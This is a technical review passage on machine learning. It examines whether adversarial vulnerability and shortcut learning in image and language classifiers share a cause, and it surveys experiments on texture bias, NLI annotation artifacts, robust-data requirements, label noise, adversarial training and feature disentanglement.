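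Testing at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays even at new hospitals. A classifier could therefore exploit a difference in infection rates between men and women and still pass a test there. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), medical networks exploit cues that people cannot readily see. Whether people can see a cue therefore does not cleanly separate shortcuts from the fragile patterns that adversarial attacks change.

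### Annotation artifacts in language

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). To build the large SNLI dataset, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write a hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) found that the workers fell into habits. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker contradicted it by writing that she was *not* taking money for them. For a neutral hypothesis, workers often added a purpose, such as providing for her family.

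These habits often make it possible to predict the label without the premise. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis reached 64% accuracy on SNLI test data with simple word counts and 72% with BERT, a pretrained language model. Guessing among the three labels gives about 33%. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem, because hypotheses written by language models contain similar artifacts.

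The identification argument applies less fully here than in the X-ray case. A classifier that ignores the premise gets more than a quarter of the examples wrong, so the training data favour comparing the sentences, except on the many examples where a word like "not" is enough to predict the label.

Models that read the premise can still compare it badly with the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. This rule would wrongly predict that "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" entails "the judge thanked the lawyer". They built a test set, HANS, with many examples where this rule and two related ones fail. BERT did very poorly on it after training on MultiNLI, the dataset behind the earlier sentence-relation task.

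One remedy is to give less weight in training to examples that a hypothesis-only model can solve. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), removing this reweighting lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.20 percentage points, so reducing the influence of artifacts need not lower ordinary accuracy. Cleaner annotation addresses artifacts in the data itself, but *HypoNLI* (2020) notes that filtering examples and annotating in several rounds take more time and money.

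### Texture or shape

The longest dispute over data and shortcuts concerns ImageNet. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They counted how often an answer matched the shape ($n_s$) or the texture ($n_t$), and defined

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

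People had a shape bias of 95.9%. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network (CNN), had one of 22.1%.

Local detail is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show whole shapes, included the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every training photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. On these stylised pictures, the patch network's score was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the ImageNet data, not the network's design, had caused the preference for texture.

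Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion without using paintings. Networks they trained directly on pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues learned to name the shape about as easily as the texture. They also studied data augmentation, the random changes made to each picture during training. The standard recipe crops photographs at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of their area. A small crop may show only an animal's fur, which makes shape a less reliable cue. Cropping at the centre instead raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training together raised it to 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

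The ordinary networks also encoded shape. A linear readout from the last convolutional stage of a frozen ResNet-50 could identify the shape in 66.2% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 80.9%, where chance is 6.25%. In AlexNet, an older network, the readout identified shape more often than texture (77.9% and 65.6%), although AlexNet's own answers also mostly followed texture. Shape was therefore mixed in with other information or left unused, and changing the data changed which cue the output followed.

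Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute how this bias was measured. The textures in the conflict pictures also carry colours and fragments of outline, and they cover the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds. Removing the background texture from the test pictures, without changing the network, raised an ordinary network's shape bias about as much as stylised training did.

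Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each viewer kept.

| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
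|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, but their texture and shape results are not directly comparable. By their own measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture signal in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape signal, so smoothing would be expected to do less damage. Comparing people with networks under the same intervention is safer. When texture was reduced, the basic ResNet-50 lost about ten times as much accuracy as people did. It therefore seems to depend on texture more than people do, even if it depends still more on local shape.

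The two methods also measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) describes conflict pictures as measuring "cue dominance under disagreement", which need not match how much ordinary recognition depends on a cue. But both sides give the training data a large role. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on other kinds of images and found that it relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images.

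### Robust learning needs more examples

For adversarial examples, the shortage may be one of quantity. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round clouds centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma\le c\,d^{1/4}.$$

The learner can estimate $\theta^*$ from $n$ examples by the average $\hat w=\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$ and classify a new input by the sign of $\hat w\cdot x$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy if $c$ is small.

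Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$, and every coordinate of $\theta^*$ is 1 or −1. After one example, each weight is the true value plus an error of about 5, so the weights are mostly noise. On a new input these errors largely cancel. The score is around 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost never wrong. An attacker who can shift each coordinate by 0.5, a tenth of its natural noise, can choose each shift based on the sign of the weight, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. This moves the score by about 20,000 and reverses nearly every answer. Averaging ten examples reduces the error to about 1.6 per weight. The same attack then moves the score by only about 7,500, and the classifier is still correct on more than 99% of inputs.

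In general, $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough, up to a constant, for robustness to shifts of $\varepsilon$ per coordinate. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than roughly $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, no learning method achieves robust accuracy much better than one half. The proof uses a single perturbation per class, so the attack transfers between classifiers. Because the result covers every learner, a network with a perfectly factored representation would be just as vulnerable.

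How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data and on what the learner assumes about them. In a second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1, as in a black-and-white picture. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to 1 or −1 erases any shift smaller than 1, so it needs no more data for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, are easier to defend than photographs.

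On CIFAR-10, they found that adversarial training fit the attacked training pictures almost perfectly, but robust accuracy on test pictures was only 47%. Clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness. More data should narrow this gap, and not all of it needs labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary error and instability, which is how often a perturbation changes the prediction. Measuring instability requires no labels, and training on extra unlabelled pictures improved robust accuracy on digits and on CIFAR-10.

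More data may not remove the loss of clean accuracy, though. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for two simple models that extra examples can widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers, at least for a while. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases where more data lowered the clean accuracy of robust models.

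### Fitting wrong labels

Large networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do well on ordinary tests. Researchers call this benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal and colleagues (2020) found that adding wrong labels to the training data sharply raised error under PGD attack, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. Stopping training before the network had memorised the wrong labels reduced this vulnerability. Nakkiran's network for black and white pictures showed the same pattern.

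A network that fits a mislabelled picture gives the wrong class at that point, and an attacker only has to reach one such point. Suppose a share $\eta$ of $N$ training labels is wrong, and a random input has probability $q$ of lying within the attacker's reach of any given training point. If the points are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability at least

$$1-(1-q)^{\eta N}.$$

With 50,000 examples, 1% wrong labels and $q=0.005$, this is 92%, even if the network is wrong only at the 500 mislabelled points. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a similar result for general data distributions. They also found that uniformly spread label errors do more harm than typical human mistakes, which cluster on ambiguous pictures.

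For photographs, $q$ is close to zero because two different pictures almost never lie within 8/255 of each other, so the formula alone guarantees little at realistic sample sizes. Wrong labels can explain much of the vulnerability in photographs only if the network extends the wrong class well beyond the mislabelled picture, which depends on how it generalises. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that this can happen in a setting where fitting the noise makes the learned function extremely fragile even though the true function is robust.

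Clean labels would not remove all adversarial examples. Sanyal and colleagues also attribute them to a poorly learned representation with boundaries that are too simple, an explanation closer to the entanglement reading. In the feature purification theorem, the dense mixture forms even with unlimited data.

### What better data repairs

Data in which a shortcut cue varies independently of the intended cue can remove that shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to tell positive from negative X-rays by sharpness or contrast alone. They succeeded on COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and failed on three collections curated by medical professionals. This result rules out only the tested shortcuts in those three collections. Researchers have to suspect a cue before they can test for it, and a network that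 loses one shortcut may learn the next simplest one.

The quantity of data matters less for shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily help, and the identification argument gives the reason. A million more pictures of cows on grass would not break the correlation between cows and grass, though they could help a network resist small perturbations by improving its estimate of every weak pattern. A few hundred pictures of cows on beaches could break the correlation but would be far too few for robustness. Flawed data contribute to both failures, but the flaws differ, so fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

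## What changes when robustness or factoring is imposed

Better data can reduce both adversarial errors and shortcut learning without anyone looking inside the network. To find out whether the representation matters, researchers can intervene on the network itself. Some use adversarial training to make it resist attacks, then examine how its representation has changed. Others force it to separate its features, then test whether it fails less often. If mixed features cause both failures, reducing the mixing should make both rarer.

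### How robust networks have become

Adversarial training makes networks only partly robust. RobustBench's documentation lists a 2019 CIFAR-10 model with 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255. A model from October 2020 reached 65.9%, and the best one in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28%. On ImageNet, where the usual bound is 4/255, Amini and colleagues reported 62.12% under AutoAttack in 2024 for the MeanSparse method.

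*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates how much these methods could still gain from scale, using scaling laws that predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from training resources and the quality of generated training pictures. The predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. In a small study, people also gave the original label to only about 90% of the pictures that AutoAttack had altered. The paper attributes the remaining 10% to attacks that changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fit, as when people no longer recognized a horse. Those pictures are not adversarial examples by the definition used here, because their true class has changed. The realistic target at this bound is therefore about 90%, about 15 points above the best networks.

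### Rebuilding a picture from its code

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) asked whether adversarial training also gives a network a better description of what a picture shows. They altered a source picture $x$ until $R(x)$, its activations in the layer before the readout, nearly matched $R(x_2)$, the activations of a target picture $x_2$. Ilyas and colleagues had used the same procedure to build their robust dataset.

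Engstrom and colleagues altered a source picture so that a network would represent it like a target picture. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result often still looked like the source, although the network represented it almost exactly as it did the target. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the result looked like the target, even when the target's class was not in the training data. When they limited how much the source picture could change, the ordinary network's activations could still get close to the target's, but the robust network's could not until the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training.

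The experimenters also altered pictures to raise the activation of a single unit. In the ordinary network, this usually produced patterns that meant nothing to a person. In the robust network, raising a given unit's activation produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting pictures, and that pattern also appeared in the test pictures that activated the unit most. The experimenters could therefore add a chosen feature to a picture by raising one unit's activation.

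It is tempting to conclude that adversarial training factors the representation. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, call robust representations "disentangled" and treat this as a reason they are easy to invert. But a mixed code can be just as easy to invert. For any rotation $Q$ of the activations,

$$\|Q\,R(x)-Q\,R(x_2)\|_2=\|R(x)-R(x_2)\|_2 ,$$

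so rotating the code leaves every rebuilt picture unchanged, even if it spreads each concept over all the units. The inversion experiment shows that the robust code keeps the visible content of a picture and gives similar codes to similar pictures. It cannot show whether the code keeps separate variables apart.

Raising a single unit's activation is a better test, because a rotation would change the result. But it shows only what the unit adds to the picture, and a test for factoring would also have to check what else changes. If adding stripes to a dog also changed how the network represented the dog's legs, the representation would be entangled even if the stripes looked clear. Comparing the unit with random directions would also help, because Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions can seem as meaningful as single units.

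### Why robust gradients look like objects

Robust networks also differ from ordinary ones in their input gradients, which give the effect of each pixel on a class score. Displayed as a picture, an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise, while a robust network's gradient often shows parts of the object. Researchers call gradients of the second kind "perceptually aligned". *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for them that does not mention factoring.

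They start from the idea that natural pictures lie on a thin sheet within the space of all possible pictures. At any picture, the gradient of a score $f$ has a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it, $\nabla_{\text{off}}f$. Let $u$ be a small random perturbation and $u_{\text{off}}$ its perpendicular part. A small perturbation changes the score by about its dot product with the gradient, so

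$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

If the network hardly reacts to perturbations that leave the sheet of realistic images, nearly all of its gradient must lie along the sheet. Moving along the sheet turns one realistic image into another, so such a gradient resembles a real change to the object.

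Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but losing sensitivity harms a network's predictions more in some directions than in others. To tell the classes apart, the network has to respond to differences along the data manifold, the surface on which the training images lie. It can become insensitive to perturbations off the manifold without making its predictions on those images any worse. Srinivas and colleagues observed this effect in ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10, but they do not prove that robust training must produce it.

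One study compared three ways of making networks robust: adversarial training, a penalty on large gradients, and randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of the input. It measured how meaningful the networks' gradients were by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, which generates realistic pictures. With all three methods, the similarity rose as the robust training got stronger, peaked, and then fell as the networks became less accurate, so extreme robustness made the gradients less meaningful.

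A network can have meaningful input gradients even if its representation is heavily mixed. One example is a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the centres of 50 positive clusters minus the sum of the centres of 50 negative ones. Its gradient equals this weight vector, so it contains only patterns that characterise real examples, and perturbations orthogonal to all the centres don't affect the output. The classifier is still fragile because it merges all the clusters of a class. More generally, two networks that compute the same function have the same input gradients, even if their hidden layers are organised differently.

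The theory also suggests why a robust network might rely on a shortcut. Srinivas and colleagues divide a picture into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier highlights only the signal. In one experiment they added the letter A to handwritten digits as a distractor. The robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this difference was larger than in the ordinary network. But if cows usually stand on grass, the grass carries information about the label, so it is part of the signal. A gradient that highlights the grass can therefore be perceptually aligned even when the network relies on a shortcut.

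### Transfer to new tasks

A more practical sign of a good representation is that it helps with tasks it was not trained for. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this on 12 image classification tasks in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They either froze an ImageNet network and trained a new linear readout, or retrained the whole network. The table shows accuracy on four of the tasks.

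| New task | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Retrained, ordinary | Retrained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft models | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Breeds of pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

With frozen layers, the robust networks did better on average in all 12 tasks, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. The average gain was about 5 percentage points, or about 2.7 without the two CIFAR tasks.

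Image resolution may explain why the CIFAR tasks gained most. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they lack fine detail when enlarged to ImageNet size. A network that relies on such detail should do badly on them, and adversarial training reduces that reliance. Salman and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the images of every task to 32 pixels and enlarging them again. Accuracy on the other tasks then varied with the strength of adversarial training in almost the same way as on CIFAR. They regard this result as suggestive and leave open why robust networks transfer well.

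Dropping fragile detail could thus produce much of the benefit without separating any features. The linear readout can't show whether the features were separated, because it can compensate for a rotation and often for substantial overlap between features. These experiments support the first premise of the entanglement reading, since adversarial training clearly changes the representation, but they don't show that it does so by reducing mixing.

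### Training networks to separate their features

Other researchers impose the separation and then attack the network. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations*, split the representation into two branches. One is trained to identify the class, and the other to tell whether the input is an original picture or an attacked one. Additional losses discourage each branch from performing the other's task and reduce the information they share. The network uses only the first branch to classify new pictures.

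The baselines on CIFAR-10 were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. The attacks used 100 steps and could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack is similar to PGD but optimises a different measure of error.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner |
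|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.53% | 44.97% | 46.95% |
| TRADES | 84.66% | 50.32% | 49.11% |
| Separate branches | 85.76% | 52.21% | 51.33% |

The separate branches gained about two points over TRADES. But Yang and colleagues also trained their network on adversarial examples, so most of its robustness probably comes from that training. To measure the effect of the separation itself, they removed the loss that reduces shared information, and accuracy on handwritten digits under PGD fell from 96.78% to 96.25%.

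The attacks were also weaker than current standards require. Yang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence. Many defences that withstood standard attacks later failed against adaptive ones. If a stronger attack lowered this network's accuracy by two points more than that of TRADES, the advantage would disappear.

Their method assumes that an attack mainly changes information irrelevant to the class, so that discarding this information protects the prediction. In *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense*, Yang et al. (2021) split images into a class-dependent part and the rest, and found that the perturbations lay mainly in the class-dependent part. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the first method divides information in the representation and the second divides it in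 the image. But Yang et al.'s result fits the view that attacks alter features that really do predict the label. A network that separated those features perfectly from everything else would still use them and remain open to attack.

*Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Models* (Ness, Marijan and Bose, 2023) compares four designs that try to represent the subject of a picture separately from cues such as background and lighting. All four use a ResNet18, and the tests cover three datasets and seven attacks. Networks that separated the two kinds of information better were more robust (correlation 0.82, p = 0.001).

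The correlation between separation and robustness is weaker evidence than it appears. The 12 results come from four designs on three datasets, but Ness and colleagues found that the degree of separation depended mostly on the design and hardly on the dataset. The results are therefore closer to four independent ones, for which the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.18. Two of the designs also include adversarial training, which alone could explain their robustness.

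### Monosemantic features and noise

A monosemantic unit responds to a single concept, unlike polysemantic units, which researchers often attribute to superposition. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained monosemantic units in two ways. They trained one network by contrastive learning with non-negative activations, a constraint that makes most activations zero. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an ordinary contrastive network. They then fitted linear readouts on 100 ImageNet classes, with either correct labels or labels that were wrong 90% of the time.

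| Features | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive network | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative contrastive network | 66.7% | 48.1% |

Networks with monosemantic features were also more accurate on test images that contained random noise or came from a different distribution. After retraining on a tenth of the labelled data, the network that kept its features monosemantic fitted the training images less closely but scored 3.9 points higher on new ones.

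None of these experiments used an adversarial attack. Random noise is a poor substitute because random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses changes that add up. Resistance to wrong labels also differs from resistance to attack, because it describes how well a readout learns from bad data, whereas an adversarial example exploits a network that has finished training.

Zhang and colleagues analyze a theoretical model of a task that depends on two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$. They compare a monosemantic feature, $x_1$, with a polysemantic one, $x_1-x_2$. The polysemantic feature separates the classes better when the labels are correct, and the monosemantic one does when at least a quarter of them are wrong. But the monosemantic network avoids interference by discarding $x_2$, so the two networks differ in how many features they store as well as in whether those features overlap.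 Evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition has the same problem, since the network may be dropping features.

Training on finer labels, which in theory keeps features of the same class apart, made networks more robust without adversarial training, so it is cleaner evidence that separation helps. The methods of Yang and colleagues and of Ness and colleagues instead separate information about the class from everything else. Neither method stops a network from merging several fragile features of a single class, which may be one reason their evidence is weaker.

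### Factored codes and new combinations

For shortcuts, the important test is whether separation helps a network handle familiar things in unfamiliar combinations, such as a cow on a beach. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) explains why it should. Suppose a network has seen a value $x$ of one feature and a value $y$ of another, but never together. In the training data,

$$p(X=x)>0,\qquad p(Y=y)>0,\qquad p(X=x,\,Y=y)=0 .$$

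When an input combines feature values from training in a new way, a network with a factored representation can still read each feature separately, whereas one with an entangled representation has to process the new combination as a whole.

Experiments have not supported this. In *The role of disentanglement in generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained autoencoders on simple pictures, leaving out certain combinations of factors, and tested whether the networks could reconstruct pictures with the missing combinations. The networks succeeded only in the easier cases, however well their codes separated the factors. The result was the same when the experimenters skipped the encoder and supplied the true, perfectly disentangled factors directly.

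The encoder can fail as well. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that encoders, regardless of their disentanglement scores, were usually unreliable outside the training distribution, for example on a cube in a colour absent from the training data. The paper suggests that a network can lose its disentanglement when the data change. A high score on familiar images therefore doesn't guarantee that the representation stays factored on images where shortcuts fail.

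Defenders of the entanglement reading could reply that such codes were never truly factored, since a factored code would have kept the variables apart in new combinations too, but this does not cover the networks that were given the true factors. Those networks, however, had a harder task than classification. Drawing a cow on a beach requires combining the animal with the background, while recognising the cow requires only ignoring the background, so a network could fail at drawing and still succeed at recognition. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls it unclear how disentanglement relates to this kind of generalisation, and notes that highly disentangled models can fail when the factors interact. For a classifier, a cow half hidden by tall grass might be such a case, because the background changes which parts of the animal are visible.

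Factoring the features also does not determine how the readout uses them. In some networks, retraining only the last layer removed much of the reliance on backgrounds without separating the features any further.

### One treatment for both failures

The argument for a common cause predates the work on superposition. A contributor to the 2019 Distill discussion argued that networks lack robustness largely because they rely on superficial patterns that happen to predict the label. On this view, adversarial examples are the worst case of a more general problem, which is that these patterns become unreliable when the data change. As evidence, the comment described networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet after training on pictures that contained only very fine detail and looked plain grey to people.

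On this account, however, fixing one failure does not necessarily fix the other. The same comment reported that adversarial training protects a network against changes to medium and fine detail but makes it worse at handling some coarse changes, such as added fog, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. The comment concluded that adversarial training makes a network rely on different superficial patterns.

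Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested this for shortcuts. Their theory uses a linear model with weights $\theta$, in which the core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates. An attacker with an $\ell_p$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can change the model's output by at most

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\delta\cdot\theta=\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

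Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small $\ell_q$ norm. Suppose a core feature equals the label and a spurious feature nearly always does. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or ½ on each. The predictions are almost the same either way, but the two choices differ in how far an attacker can move the output.

| Attack | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
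| $\ell_1$ | $\varepsilon$ | $0.5\,\varepsilon$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\varepsilon$ | $0.71\,\varepsilon$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

Using the spurious feature makes the model more robust to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, because the attacker has to spread a limited perturbation budget over more features. It does not help against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it is enough, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move the output by only $\varepsilon/3$.

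This trade-off arises even though the two features are perfectly separate in the input, so it does not require entanglement. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that core and spurious features may be entangled in real images, a case their theory does not cover.

They then tested 20 ImageNet networks, ten adversarially trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. One test pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from random pictures. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds shows how much a network relies on the usual backgrounds. This drop was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For the ResNet50 trained against the largest $\ell_2$ attacks, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its same-class value, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet50.

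The result on Waterbirds was similar. After the experimenters fitted a new readout on the ordinary, unbalanced training set, all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the other background.

Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet50 in the background test had 56.13% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.80% for the ordinary one. A network that recognises objects less well might rely on the background for that reason alone. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on changed pictures by its accuracy on ImageNet. When blur, noise and similar corruptions affected object and background alike, the ratio was about the same for robust and ordinary networks. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions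 and settings, the ratio was lower for the robust networks. Lower overall accuracy should have reduced both ratios, so the problem seems specific to changes that break a spurious correlation.

This may also explain why adversarial training helped with corrupted medical images in Mouton and colleagues' experiments, since blur and noise don't change how the visible cues relate to the label.

Moayeri and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, strengthening a shortcut and measuring robustness. They tinted most CIFAR-10 pictures from five of the classes red and most from the other five green, then trained ordinary networks on them. On test pictures with the same correlation, the networks were more accurate under attack when the tint was more reliable. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean pictures. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual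 attack bound of 8/255, so an attacker at that bound could not remove it. Grass behind a cow is also a spurious but robust feature, so training against small perturbations does not discourage a network from using it and sometimes encourages greater use.

The evidence against a single cause has limits. The increase in background reliance was much smaller for $\ell_\infty$ training, and some wide networks trained that way relied on backgrounds less than ordinary ones did, which the theory does not explain. The experiments also varied robustness rather than mixing. But Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in adversarially trained ResNet18s on ImageNet, and Moayeri and colleagues included networks of the same kind in their tests. If both findings are right, feature overlap fell while attacks became less effective and reliance on backgrounds often grew. Superposition could then still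 contribute to adversarial examples, but it would be a poor candidate for the cause of both failures. However, neither study measured overlap and background reliance in the same networks, and sparse autoencoders estimate overlap only indirectly.
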